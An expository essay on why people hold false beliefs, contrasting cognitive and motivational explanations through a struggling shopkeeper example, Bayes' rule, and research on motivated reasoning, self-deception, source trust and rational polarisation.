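# Why hard questions make self-deception easier: cognitive and motivational explanations of false belief

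## What separates a cognitive from a motivational explanation of a false belief?

Psychologists, philosophers and economists mostly explain false beliefs in one of two ways. In a cognitive explanation, the error comes from limited information, attention or skill, or from trust in the wrong source, and the believer's wishes play no part. In a motivational explanation, the error comes from the believer's interest in holding the belief, whether or not it is true. Psychologists have debated the two for decades, calling them "cold" and "hot" cognition.

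Suppose a woman owns a hardware shop that has lost money for two years. She believes she can save it, but she is wrong, because a larger store on the ring road has permanently taken most of her customers.

The cognitive explanation is that her books are patchy and she misread them. She writes down the takings but not always the bills, and she lumps the spring stock in with the running costs. Sales rose in November and December, and she mistook the Christmas rise for a recovery. This explanation doesn't depend on the shop being hers, so she would have made the same mistake if a friend had asked her to look over the same books for someone else's shop.

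On the motivational explanation, the shopkeeper would not have believed her shop could survive if she had nothing to lose. Her savings are in the lease, her father opened the shop, and closing it would mean admitting to the whole street that she had failed. So she dwells on the good weeks and finds a special reason for each bad one, such as roadworks in March or the weather in April. If she looked at a stranger's shop with the same figures, she would see within ten minutes that it could not survive. The two explanations disagree about what she would believe if her evidence and skill stayed the same but she had no stake in the answer.

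On a third view, cognitive and motivational causes work together. Because the patchy books and erratic trend do not settle the question, her wish to keep the shop can determine what she believes. This is the thesis of the essay *The harder it is to find the truth*.

### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defined a motive as any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out, and distinguished two kinds. Someone with an accuracy goal wants to reach whatever conclusion is true, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion. Because this definition includes even the wish to be right, some researchers have held that all reasoning is motivated. Most use "motivated reasoning" more narrowly, to mean gathering, weighing or recalling evidence in a way that favours a wanted conclusion. A motivational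 explanation of a false belief always involves a directional goal.

Experimenters create an accuracy goal by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by warning them that they will have to justify their judgments to others. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people with this goal relied less on first impressions and, when grading essays, less on ethnic stereotypes. But people who try to be accurate can still make mistakes. Kunda also cites an experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger in which people who expected to justify their predictions gave irrelevant details more weight than others did, apparently because they thought harder about those details.

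One person can have both goals. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat them as separate quantities, so someone may care a great deal both about being right and about the answer being yes. Other researchers place them on a single scale, where more of one means less of the other. The shop owner's case casts doubt on the single scale. She will lose her house if she misjudges the shop, so she has a strong reason to judge it well, but she also badly wants it to survive. On Kunda's account, she can believe what she wants only if she first finds a justification that seems reasonable.

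### Prior belief and Bayes' rule

Apart from what she wants, there is what she already thought. A prior belief is how probable a person took a claim to be before seeing new evidence, and Bayes' rule is the piece of probability theory that fixes how far the evidence should move it. In words, the odds on the claim after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. That is the odds form, as in LessWrong's *Bayes' rule*. The more familiar form uses probabilities:

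$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $H$ is the claim and $E$ is the evidence. $P(H)$ is the prior, $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and $P(E)$ is the probability of seeing it at all. The result, $P(H \mid E)$, is the probability of the claim given the evidence.

Suppose the owner starts 75% sure that she can save the shop, which is odds of 3 to 1. Then she has a losing quarter, and losing quarters are twice as common in shops that will fail as in shops that will recover. Her odds should fall to 3 to 2, or 60%. Her accountant, who began at 20%, should fall to about 11%. If both follow the rule, they still disagree about whether the shop will probably survive. Three more losing quarters should take the owner down to about 16%.

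In a card problem, nobody disputes the numbers that go into the formula, because anyone can count the cards. Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, works through a pack with one card missing, where ten draws without an ace raise the chance that the missing card is an ace from about 7.7% to 9.5%. A shop owner can't count the ways a shop recovers, so she has to estimate how often a viable shop has a bad quarter. If she sets that figure too high, she can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer. She may set it too high because she knows little about retail, or because she wants to.

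### False, irrational, motivated

Writers on this subject often run together whether a belief is false, whether it is irrational on the evidence, and whether a motive caused it. The shop owner can believe that her shop will survive in at least five ways, and the answers come apart:

| What happens | Is the belief false? | Does her own evidence point the other way? | Did a wish produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
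| A bookkeeper hides the debts, and the accounts she sees look healthy | Yes | No | No |
| One crowded Saturday sticks in her mind and outweighs fifty quiet ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| She explains away every bad month because she cannot bear to close | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She leaves the bank's letters unopened, and what she has read looks fine | Yes | No | Yes |
| She explains away every bad month, and then a housing estate goes up next door and saves the shop | No | Yes | Yes |

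The crowded Saturday is a case of what psychologists call cold bias. In *Real self-deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1997) lists several sources of it. Vivid facts get more attention than dull ones, and people testing an idea look more for cases that fit it than for cases that don't. People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they may believe that far more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, even though they have no stake in the answer.

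But a wish can trigger the same mental process. If the owner's hopes make that Saturday so vivid, the explanation is motivational, even though the error comes from an ordinary quirk of memory. So to tell which kind of error it is, an observer has to know both the mental process behind it and what started that process.

Philosophers disagree about whether the unopened letters are a case of self-deception. Mele describes a similar case, in which a historian hopes that Plato shared her philosophical position, searches the texts for support and misses obvious evidence against it. By the end, the evidence she has may favour her view. Mele would still call her self-deceived, but Donald Davidson and others require that a person's own evidence go against the belief. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, asks whether some beliefs that seem irrational, including some that arise from self-deception,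 may be appropriate responses to the evidence.

In the housing estate case, the owner is right by luck. Nobody can be deceived in believing a truth, so in Mele's terms she is not self-deceived in this belief, even though her thinking was as biased as before.

### Lying to oneself

Philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on lying to another person. A liar knows the truth and tries to make someone else believe the opposite. If self-deception works the same way, the shop owner must know that the shop is finished and intentionally bring herself to believe that it is not.

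This raises two puzzles. The static puzzle is how she could believe, at the same time, that the shop is finished, as the deceiver does, and that it is not, as the victim does. The dynamic puzzle is how her plan could work, since she has to know what she is doing to trick herself on purpose, and the trick should fail on anyone who knows about it.

A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible. Those who think self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves usually divide the self in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two versions of this view. The first separates the deceiver from the deceived in time. An official destroys the records of a crime and plants false ones, counting on her poor memory, and a year later she sincerely believes she is innocent. The second divides the mind. Davidson argued that a person can believe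 a claim and also believe its opposite, as long as a mental boundary keeps the two from being combined into a single belief that both are true. Few real self-deceivers plan a year ahead, however, and many seem to deceive themselves on the spot. The mental boundary has no other use in psychology, so it looks like an invention to save the theory.

Psychologists have looked for the double belief in experiments. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices, and some who denied hearing their own voice still showed the skin response that goes with recognising it. Mele answers that a bodily reaction is not itself a belief, and that another team got similar results with the voices of acquaintances. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could stand it, then told some that higher tolerance meant a healthy heart and others that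 lower tolerance did. On a second attempt, people tended to change their times in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele accepts the shift and the denial but thinks the hidden belief isn't needed to explain them, since the wish for a healthy heart can explain both. He claims only that the double belief is possible but unproven.

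Mele's own account does without the double belief and without the intention. In one ordinary sense, to deceive is simply to cause a false belief, and people do that by accident all the time. He proposes four conditions that are together enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats the relevant evidence in a way that some motive has biased.
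3. That treatment produces the belief, and by no freak route.
4. The evidence the person has at the time gives better support to the opposite.

His example is Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She lingers over photographs of the two of them because they comfort her, and turns away from memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She does both on purpose. She comes to believe, falsely, that he cared for her more than for anyone else, though she never intended to mislead herself.

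Critics have pressed Mele hardest to explain why people deceive themselves about only some of the many things they want to be true. José Luis Bermúdez argues that an intention would explain which ones. Mele answers that the evidence people need depends on how much harm a mistake would do them. Parents whose son is accused of treason would suffer terribly if they wrongly believed him guilty, so they need little evidence to believe him innocent. The agents who work under him may like him just as much, but they could die if they wrongly believed him innocent, so they need far more evidence. Bermúdez objects that people do not always deceive themselves even when wrongly rejecting the belief they want would be worse for them than wrongly accepting it, and he is surely right. But intentionalists have the same problem, because they must explain why the intention forms on one occasion and not on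 another.

The ordinary use of the term "self-deception" does not settle the dispute. In *Self-Deception*, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024) gave 160 people stories like Beth's and varied whether the character meant to fool herself, whether she knew the truth beforehand and whether she ended up with the false belief. People rated each story from 0 to 100 as a case of self-deception. Ending up with the false belief added about 14 points, knowing the truth about 8 and intending the deception about 6, but every version averaged above the midpoint, even the one with none of the three. The result for intention is the least reliable, because participants who were told that the character did not intend to deceive herself still rated her intention at 68 out of 100. In a second experiment, 304 people rated stories with a motive about 5 points higher than stories with an unmotivated bias, and about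 10 points higher than stories with an outside accident such as missing photographs. In a third, each participant judged dozens of cases. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen report in a summary on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2025) that most people weigh several features and judge by similarity to a typical case.

From here on, self-deception means forming or keeping a false belief, against the evidence one has, because one has a motive to hold it. This definition is close to Mele's four conditions and does not require the person to secretly know the truth or plan the deception. It excludes the owner with the unopened letters, whose case is only motivated reasoning. It includes the jealous husband who decides on scant evidence that his wife is unfaithful. He does not want it to be true, but his dread of being made a fool of can be motive enough to believe it.

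## How can people who want the truth end up with confident false beliefs?

A shop owner can count her own stock, but people cannot directly observe most of the things they have opinions about, such as wars, inflation, the climate and the honesty of politicians. They can be badly wrong about these things without wanting to be.

In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann described an ocean island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. The island had no telegraph cable, and the mail steamer came once every sixty days. When it arrived in mid-September, the captain told the islanders that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks. All that time, they had gone on treating one another as friends. Lippmann thought the rest of Europe differed from the islanders only in the length of the delay. In late July, people all over the world were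 still making goods that they would never be able to ship.

The world is also too big to take in, so faster news would not have solved the problem. Lippmann borrows a character from a Sinclair Lewis novel, Miss Sherwin of Gopher Prairie, who tries to think about the war in France. She has never been there and cannot imagine three million men. Professional soldiers can't either, so they think in divisions. She has no maps of the divisions, so she pictures the French general Joffre and the Kaiser fighting a personal duel. Lippmann calls such a picture a pseudo-environment. People respond to the picture but act in the real world, where a mistake soon shows. If they only think and feel, the mistake can last for years.

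In his 1960 lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, the philosopher Karl Popper criticised the doctrine that truth is manifest, meaning that anyone who looks at the truth honestly will recognise it. If that were so, ignorance would need a special explanation, such as prejudice or a conspiracy to hide the facts. Popper thought knowledge was harder to explain than ignorance. He granted that the doctrine had encouraged people to think for themselves, but he also blamed it for fanaticism, since people who think the truth is plain will suppose that only the wicked deny it. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman made a similar case about modern government in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019). To predict what a policy will do, someone has to know how thousands of people will interpret it, and their ideas differ and are mostly hidden. Honest voters and honest, intelligent officials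 can therefore misjudge a policy's effects.

Most people feel that they see the world as it is, which psychologists call "naive realism." Lee Ross and Andrew Ward, who described it in the 1990s, thought that it shapes how people understand disagreement. If I see things as they are, any reasonable person with the same information should agree with me. Someone who disagrees may not have heard the facts, so I explain them. If she still disagrees, I conclude that she is stupid or has some reason not to admit the truth. It rarely occurs to me that she formed a different view as honestly as I formed mine. Naive realism therefore makes people too quick to give motivational explanations of other people's beliefs, though some of those explanations may be right.

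### Whom to believe

Honest people can disagree simply because they have heard different things. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook gave an example on Sean Carroll's *Mindscape* podcast in October 2025. When researchers show Americans a sample of false headlines, people on the right believe more of them than people on the left. According to Pennycook, far more falsehood also circulates on the American right, and this holds even when panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans decide what counts as false. Some of the difference in belief may therefore come from what people have seen before rather than from how they judge it.

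Nobody can personally check the safety of a vaccine or a century of temperature records, so people settle these questions by deciding whom to trust. The philosopher Neil Levy bases his theory of error on this fact in *Bad Beliefs* (2022). He defines a bad belief as one that conflicts with the view of the recognised experts when the believer could easily find out what the experts think or why. His main examples are climate change denial, vaccine rejection and creationism. Levy had started writing a book that blamed such beliefs on failures of rationality, but he changed his mind.

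Levy compares people with such beliefs to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have tampered with the map from the tourist office. The tourist read the map correctly and had no reason to suspect it. Similarly, most people who accept evolution could not defend it against a well-prepared creationist. They believe it because they trust their teachers, and in Levy's view the creationist does the same with worse sources.

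Levy relies heavily on "higher-order evidence", which is evidence about the quality of other evidence and consists mostly of what other people think. A voter may know nothing about the candidates, but if a kind and well-informed friend is voting Green, that is some evidence that the Green candidate has good policies. Levy even defends voters who favour the names at the top of the ballot paper. He points out that people tend to list the best things first, and that the order matters only to voters who find the choice difficult. This seems generous, since officials often set the order by lot or by alphabet, and a voter who knew that would have no reason to follow it. Levy's argument about vaccines and the climate does not depend on this defence.

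People also give more weight to sources who share their values. Many psychologists see this as motivated reasoning, in which people agree with their own side because they want to belong to it. Dan Kahan and colleagues, for example, asked people whether equally qualified scientists were experts on climate change, nuclear waste or gun control. People were more likely to say yes when the scientist's view matched the usual one in their own cultural group.

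According to *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024), someone who cared only about accuracy might also favor sources from her own party. She would want sources that are competent and mean her well, and sharing a party is some evidence of both. For a voter who wants universal healthcare, the best scheme for funding prescription drugs is partly the one that best delivers what she cares about. She cannot work out which scheme that is, but an expert from her own party is more likely to be aiming for it. People from her background may also know things about its problems that outsiders don't. The more bitterly the parties fight over a question, the more reason the other side has to mislead her. So someone seeking accuracy should rely most on her own side in the most bitter debates, where outsiders are also most likely to accuse her of tribalism.

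Critics have found weak points in this argument. Alex Worsnip notes that politicians exploit their own supporters too. Boyd Millar points out that a public statement reaches both supporters and opponents, so an industrialist who lied in public about pollution would risk losing his own supporters' trust. Elise Woodard doubts that people choose a party because it shares their values, and cites figures on voters whose opinion on some issue no longer matched their party's. In cases where the two later matched again, 53% of the time voters had changed their opinion to fit the party, and only 28% of the time had they changed their party to fit the opinion. But an opinion on one issue is not a value. A voter who kept her values but changed her mind about a tax because a party she trusted told her to would be doing what the accuracy account predicts.

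### Thinking too little

Pennycook gave Carroll a simpler explanation, that people mostly believe false things because they haven't thought about them. He agreed when Carroll summed up the problem as unmotivated reasoning. He doubts that people put extra effort into convincing themselves of what they want to be true, as the motivational view claims they do.

One test question asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Many people want to say first, because they picture the overtaking and think no further. The answer is second, as people see once they think for a moment. Researchers have also asked people how profound they find sentences that a website assembles at random from the buzzwords of the New Age author Deepak Chopra, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." People who rely more on their gut feelings find these sentences more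 profound.

He thinks the same habit explains political falsehoods. *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) tested that explanation against motivated reasoning with 3,446 online workers. He also points out that people who believe one conspiracy theory are likely to believe others, sometimes including one that contradicts it. A simple motivational explanation has trouble with this, since it is hard to want two incompatible things to be true. The explanation is more plausible if people want the authorities to be lying, because either theory would satisfy that wish.

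Too little thought can also leave people confident. Pennycook and his colleagues show people images so blurred that everyone is guessing, ask whether each shows, say, a chimpanzee or a baseball player, and then ask how many they got right. Some people think they did well although their guesses are no better than anyone else's. These people are also more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Pennycook argues that they must already have been overconfident, because the task is new to everyone. He says this work is at an early stage.

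He accepts that motives sometimes matter, since some people have something to sell and some are trolls. He also admits to being irrational about the Toronto Maple Leafs, the ice hockey team he supports. But he thinks many of the false beliefs people hold on bad evidence come from not having thought.

Neither Levy nor Pennycook explains false beliefs by people's wishes, but they would give opposite advice. Pennycook wants people to stop and question what they read. Levy thinks that a layperson who works through the evidence on a technical question is more likely to lose knowledge than to gain it, and should defer to experts. Each seems right about his own examples. A minute's thought is enough to see that a random string of buzzwords means nothing, but an amateur who spends a month reading about a dispute over climate models may still be unable to judge it, and may end up more confident and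 more wrong. The people Pennycook describes also don't quite fit the description of wanting the truth, because although they have no directional goal, their accuracy goal is weak.

### Making a hard problem simple

Even people who think about a question and have money at stake can lose sight of how uncertain they should be. In *Model Uncertainty*, Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) asked Americans online to estimate the value of eight invented companies. A computer had secretly chosen the correct formula from two options by a simulated coin flip. One formula used the chief executive's competence and the support staff, and the other used the number of products and the cost of research. Each participant got a hint about which formula was right and knew the hint had a 65% chance of being true.

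Suppose the hint favours the chief-executive formula, which values a company at 51, while the product formula values it at 18. The best guess allows for both possibilities:

$$0.65 \times 51 + 0.35 \times 18 \approx 39$$

Someone who treats the hint as certain will answer 51.

Musolff and Zimmermann gave some participants the two values and had the others calculate them from expressions such as $C \times S - C - S + 10$, where $C$ is the chief executive's competence and $S$ the support staff. The main analysis covered 230 people who had shown in practice rounds that they could do the calculations. The share of guesses that completely ignored the less likely formula was 59% among participants who were given the values and 80% among those who had to calculate them. Participants had to hold the mouse over a formula to see its details, which let the economists measure attention. Those who had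 to calculate spent about 14 seconds per company on the favoured formula and 3 on the other, while the rest divided their time more evenly, at under 3 seconds and about 1.5.

In a repeat with 336 people, participants also said how sure they were that their guesses were, on average, within ten points of the best possible guess. Those with the harder task were more confident, although they had ignored the uncertainty more often. The same happened when 203 people could bet up to ten dollars on being that close. Earlier studies of other tasks had usually found that complexity makes people less confident. Here, working with a single formula seems to have made the problem look settled.

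Participants had no reason to hope that chief executives mattered more than products, so this is a clear case of a harder task increasing confidence without wishful thinking. But their beliefs about the formulas were roughly accurate. When the economists asked how likely the favoured formula was to be correct, people with the easy task said about 68% on average and people with the hard task about 71%. Both figures are close to the correct 65%, and the difference between them could easily be chance. Participants remembered that the hint might be wrong, but ignored this both when they made their estimates and when they judged them.

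### How people who want the truth can move apart

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave the same mixed set of studies on the death penalty to people who thought it deterred murder and people who doubted it. Both groups became more convinced of what they already thought. Many psychologists took this as proof that people bend evidence to fit their views. In *Apparent Bias* (2019), the economists Benoît and Dubra argue that unbiased people who follow Bayes' rule would often become more convinced of their original views too.

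In an experiment, Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence an article about a false alarm that had put American forces on heightened alert for three minutes, until officials realised the mistake. Supporters became more convinced that deterrence was safe, and opponents more convinced that it was dangerous. Whether the story is good or bad news depends on whether safety rests mainly on the warning system, which failed, or on the safeguards behind it, which worked, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

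It is harder to explain why the supporters are the ones who trust safeguards. Benoît and Dubra argue that most of Plous's subjects already knew about the false alarm, and that those who cared most about safeguards had found it reassuring, which was partly why they became supporters.

Formally, evidence is equivocal if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false on one view of the background question, and likelier when the claim is false on the other view. Suppose that, if safeguards are what matters, a false alarm that officials catch in time has a probability of 0.6 if deterrence is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. If the warning system is what matters, the two probabilities swap. Ann is 80% sure that safeguards are what matters and Bob only 20% sure, but both start undecided about deterrence. They hear of two such incidents and apply Bayes' rule correctly each time:

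| Belief that deterrence is safe | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | 50% | 50% |
| After the first incident | 60% | 40% |
| After the second incident | 68% | 32% |

An experimenter who met the two people after the first incident would find a mild supporter and a mild opponent. If the experimenter then showed them both the same article about the second incident, their views would move further apart.

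The model also predicts when polarisation should not happen. If the new evidence is of an unfamiliar kind, people's earlier opinions rest on something else, so supporters and opponents have no reason to read it differently. Polarisation should be strongest among people with strong opinions and among experts who know the same evidence and still disagree, two patterns that researchers often treat as signs of bias. Beliefs in the model converge in the long run. Benoît and Dubra show that the experiments could have produced the same results without any bias, although Ann might also have decided that safeguards matter because she liked the thought of being safe.

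Their model does not explain how people can foresee their own drift. A standard Bayesian cannot, because if she expected the next piece of evidence to raise her confidence, she should have raised it already. Yet someone who subscribes to a left-wing newspaper can guess which way a year of reading will move her. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) offers a proof that such predictable shifts can be rational, but only when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. Dorst gave an example in MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree*. A reader who finds a flaw in a study has clear evidence against it, but if she looks and finds none, she may not know what to conclude. So if she looks for flaws mainly in studies she disagrees with, she will tend to move further from their conclusions, because finding a flaw changes her mind a good deal and finding none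 hardly changes it.

Limited memory can push people's beliefs apart even when they all hear the same reasons. In *Rational social and political polarization*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018) simulated 50 people discussing a question, such as whether a defendant is guilty. There were 500 possible reasons, some for and some against, each with a fixed strength. Each simulated person could remember only seven reasons and believed whatever those seven supported on balance. At each step, one person, picked at random, shared a reason with the whole group, and anyone who then had eight had to forget one.

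The result depended on which reason group members forgot. When they forgot one at random, or the weakest, the group ended up agreeing. When they forgot the weakest reason against the view that all eight reasons supported on balance, only 45 of 1,000 groups agreed. The rest usually split into two camps, each more confident than before. When new reasons also arrived from outside the group, none of 1,000 groups agreed.

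Singer and colleagues defend that last rule as rational. In their example, Ada can remember only four reasons. She has reasons of strength 6 and 7 in favour of a claim and 6 and 8 against, so she leans against it by 1. Then she learns a new reason in favour, of strength 5, and leans in favour by 4. If she forgot the weakest reason, which is the new one, she would return to a view she has just seen to be wrong. They also stress that she weighs each new reason before forgetting anything, so she can still change her mind, unlike someone who rejects unwelcome evidence on sight. But in the same example, their rule makes her overconfident. She forgets the 6 against, which leaves 18 in favour and 8 against, so she leans in favour by 10 when everything she has heard supports only 4. If she knew her memory worked this way, she ought to trust it less.

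### Why do the mistakes suit the people who make them?

These accounts all explain how people can be wrong, and some explain how they can be confident as well, but none alone predicts which way the mistakes will go. If false beliefs came only from missing information, laziness or forgetfulness, slave owners should have been as likely as anyone else to conclude that slavery was wrong. The philosopher Dan Williams has raised a version of this objection against Levy. He argues that bad beliefs appear where mistakes do the believer little harm and bias benefits them, and that this is why people who are shrewd about most things can be so unreasonable about politics.

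Levy, in *Response to Commentators* (2023), replies that people think shallowly about everything, and that observers notice it more in politics because they pay more attention there. People who benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to accept it, he argues, because they mostly hear from others who benefit and lack dissenting voices they have good reason to trust. The oppressed find it easier to see through the official story because they have less reason to think that the people telling it wish them well. Levy accepts the uncomfortable consequence that an ordinary person in a racist society may be rational in believing its ideology. He does not rule out wishes altogether, and writes that beneficiaries accept oppression "not (just) because they're motivated to".

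The argument about trusting one's own party makes this reply stronger. A coal miner might hear about climate change from his union, his employer and the local paper. All three would lose if the mines closed, and all three have been right about plenty of other things. He trusts them because they share his interests, but those interests also make them likely to be wrong in a direction that suits him. He could come to a convenient false belief because of his sources' motives, without his own wishes having any effect.

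How much biased sources explain depends on how people come to have them. According to *Nautilus*, misinformation makes up a negligible share of what most people read and watch in Britain, the United States and northern and western Europe, and its heaviest consumers tend to be strong partisans already. Some of them may be looking for arguments to support what they have already decided to believe. If so, their sources don't fully explain their beliefs, because they chose sources that fit those beliefs. Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* goes further, and treats many unfounded beliefs as responses to social rewards rather than the result of propaganda fooling credulous people.

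The reply is weakest when a belief is about the believer's own life. The shop owner has not read in a newspaper that her shop will recover, and her accountant, who is best placed to advise her, thinks it will fail. If she trusts him about her tax return and a friend's business but not about her own shop, neither a lack of information nor misplaced trust can explain the difference.

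## How do wishes and interests shape belief, and what holds them back?

A shop owner may trust her accountant about everything except her own shop. She wants the shop to survive, but she can't simply decide to believe that it will. Kunda argued that motives work through ordinary reasoning, by affecting which facts people look up or remember and which rules they use to judge them. Each step can look reasonable, even to the person taking it.

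### From the wish to the belief

Suppose the owner wants to find out how shops like hers have fared. She searches for shops that survived the arrival of a superstore and finds several. Everything she reads is accurate, but she hasn't searched for the shops that closed. She also stops after three encouraging stories, though she would have kept reading after three gloomy ones. People seem to follow politics in a similar way. Levy's critic Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, cites evidence that partisans take in more news when it suits their party, and that heavy coverage of an event often improves knowledge only among those who welcome it.

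People sometimes avoid finding out things they fear are true. John Locke wrote in 1689 that "many men forbear to cast up their accounts" when they fear their affairs are in a bad way. In *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, Williams (2020) distinguishes this from the ordinary ignorance of people who lack the time or money to learn something. People whose ignorance is motivated would stay ignorant even if learning took no time or money. For example, many people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV refuse free, accurate and anonymous tests.

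Dread is one reason for leaving the bank's letters unopened, but Williams describes others. Knowledge can force a decision. A wife who admitted to herself that her husband was having an affair might feel she had to leave him, and an owner who added up her debts might feel she had to close. Ignorance can also protect people from blame, as some of those involved in Watergate hoped. An owner who hasn't read the letters can tell her suppliers, more or less honestly, that she knows of no problem. She may be well aware of why she left them unopened.

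People can hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. In one of Kunda's experiments, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had similar background beliefs about caffeine. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

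People can lower their standards of evidence as well as raise them. Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, found that people were more willing to count an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion as evidence when it favoured a belief they preferred. When a customer tells the owner that the street would be lost without her, for example, she treats the remark as market research, yet she complains that two years of accounts don't capture goodwill. Jettinghoff thinks lowering the standard is harder to excuse than being extra suspicious of a surprising claim. He may be right, although a story that fits what someone already believes is somewhat more likely to be true.

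A wish can affect which rule of reasoning comes to mind. In one puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. When people judge how likely the witness is to be right, they usually overlook how few of the city's cabs are green. Ginossar and Trope asked some people to answer as the green company's lawyer would. These people did use the figure, and they thought the witness much less likely to be right when green cabs were rare. Kunda cautions that playing a lawyer may simply have made them think harder.

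Wishes can also affect which memories come to mind. Kunda, Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong led some students to think that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. When asked for events from their own lives, the first group recalled more introverted memories than the second and tended to think of them first. In another study, students led to see introversion as desirable were also quicker to recall such memories. In the same way, the owner may remember the queue on one Saturday before she remembers any quiet Tuesday.

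### The need for a justification

People plainly don't believe whatever they like, so the influence of wishes must have limits. Kunda's main thesis is that people who want a conclusion still try to be rational. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They then have what the psychologists Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg called an "illusion of objectivity". Their reasons are real, but they don't notice that they have used only some of what they know, or that with a different wish they might have built an equally good case for the opposite.

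In the experiments Kunda reviewed, wishes changed people's beliefs, but usually not by much. When extraverts learned that introversion was the better trait, they rated themselves as less extraverted than before, but still as extraverts. Students who had agreed to write in favour of police brutality on campus became less opposed to it but remained opposed. People who felt threatened by a study about caffeine rated its methods lower than other readers did, but could still tell its stronger points from its weaker ones.

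Later accounts of the death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper often leave out that supporters and opponents alike moved towards a single study's conclusion after reading it, before the experimenters gave them any criticisms of it. They rejected the unwelcome study only once they had a list of its faults. Kunda concluded that people will believe undesirable evidence if they can't refute it, but will refute it if they can. On this account, the owner's belief depends on the excuses she can find as well as on how much she loves the shop. She can blame roadworks for one bad quarter, but she may have no excuse if the bank calls in the loan.

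Kunda inferred much of this from the limits on how far people's beliefs shift. If their beliefs shift only a little, people have presumably consulted what they already believed. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they care about seeming objective to themselves, because they may just be unable to forget what they know.

### People who know they are biased

In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023), Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo tested whether people need to think themselves objective. They asked 347 Americans whether they believed claims such as that God exists, that people have free will or that scientists will soon cure cancer, and how far their evidence supported each claim. Participants also rated whether believing it would make them better or more helpful people, and whether it would make their lives easier or make others like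 them more.

People mostly followed their evidence, believing 90% of the claims they thought it favoured and 17% of the rest. But of the claims they thought the evidence did not favour, they believed 43% of those they rated in the top fifth for moral benefits, and they generally felt justified in doing so. They made no such exception for claims that would merely make life pleasanter. The result is a correlation, so some people may have started with the belief and come to see it as good for them.

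Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence on this point because the researchers randomly assigned what each person read. They found two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants with almost identical methods. One reported that ethnic minority customers tipped less than white customers, and the other found no difference. Each of 1,070 participants read about the methods of one study, and then either its aims or its results. Those who saw only the aims of the first study rated its quality at 3.84 out of 7, and those who saw its results rated it at 3.49. Ratings of the second study were almost the same either way, at 3.63 and 3.65. Prior belief can't easily explain the first study's lower rating, since people in a pilot survey had on average guessed that Black customers tipped less.

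Participants then rated how much they had been influenced by their views on whether it is disrespectful to judge people's tipping by their race. On a seven-point scale, those who had marked the study down reported more influence (4.24) than those who had seen only its aims (3.59), so they were not claiming to be objective. Across the whole experiment, 74% of participants said their views had influenced them by the right amount. The bias was small, about a third of a point, and a group can be right on average about its bias while many of its members are wrong about their own.

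Jettinghoff found a self-serving bias in people who approved of letting social or emotional goals affect their beliefs, but not in those who disapproved. When he gave people a moral motive, however, even those who said that only evidence should count treated favourable anecdotes as evidence. Kunda's illusion of objectivity seems to describe this last group well.

So Kunda's thesis needs a limit. People hide a bias from themselves when they would be ashamed of it, and most would be ashamed to admit believing something because it is comforting. If the owner believes in the shop only so that she can sleep at night, she needs a reason, such as roadworks, to justify her belief. If she thinks she owes it to her father to keep faith with his shop, she may say openly that she believes in it whatever the figures show.

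### Comfort, confidence and price

None of this explains why people have such wishes, or why evolution left people able to indulge them. Economists start with the benefits of belief. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) treats beliefs rather like possessions, which people value and invest in. A belief may reduce anxiety, give hope, support a good opinion of oneself or express membership of a group, and people trade these benefits against accuracy, usually without noticing. Optimism can also have a practical benefit, because it can keep someone working on a long project that she would otherwise abandon. A little too much confidence may therefore have helped the owner get through her first hard winter.

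In his lecture *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, Bénabou (2014) contrasted motivated beliefs with fixed errors such as ignoring base rates, the background figures that people forget in the cab puzzle. Motivated beliefs resist evidence, he said, but respond to what people gain or lose by holding them and to how much is at stake. The economist Bryan Caplan had already made the losses central to his idea of "rational irrationality" in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). If people enjoy some beliefs more than others, we should expect them to indulge those beliefs most where a mistake harms them least. Caplan does not mean that people calculate this, only that they relax their standards when little depends on their answer and become more careful when a mistake would hurt them.

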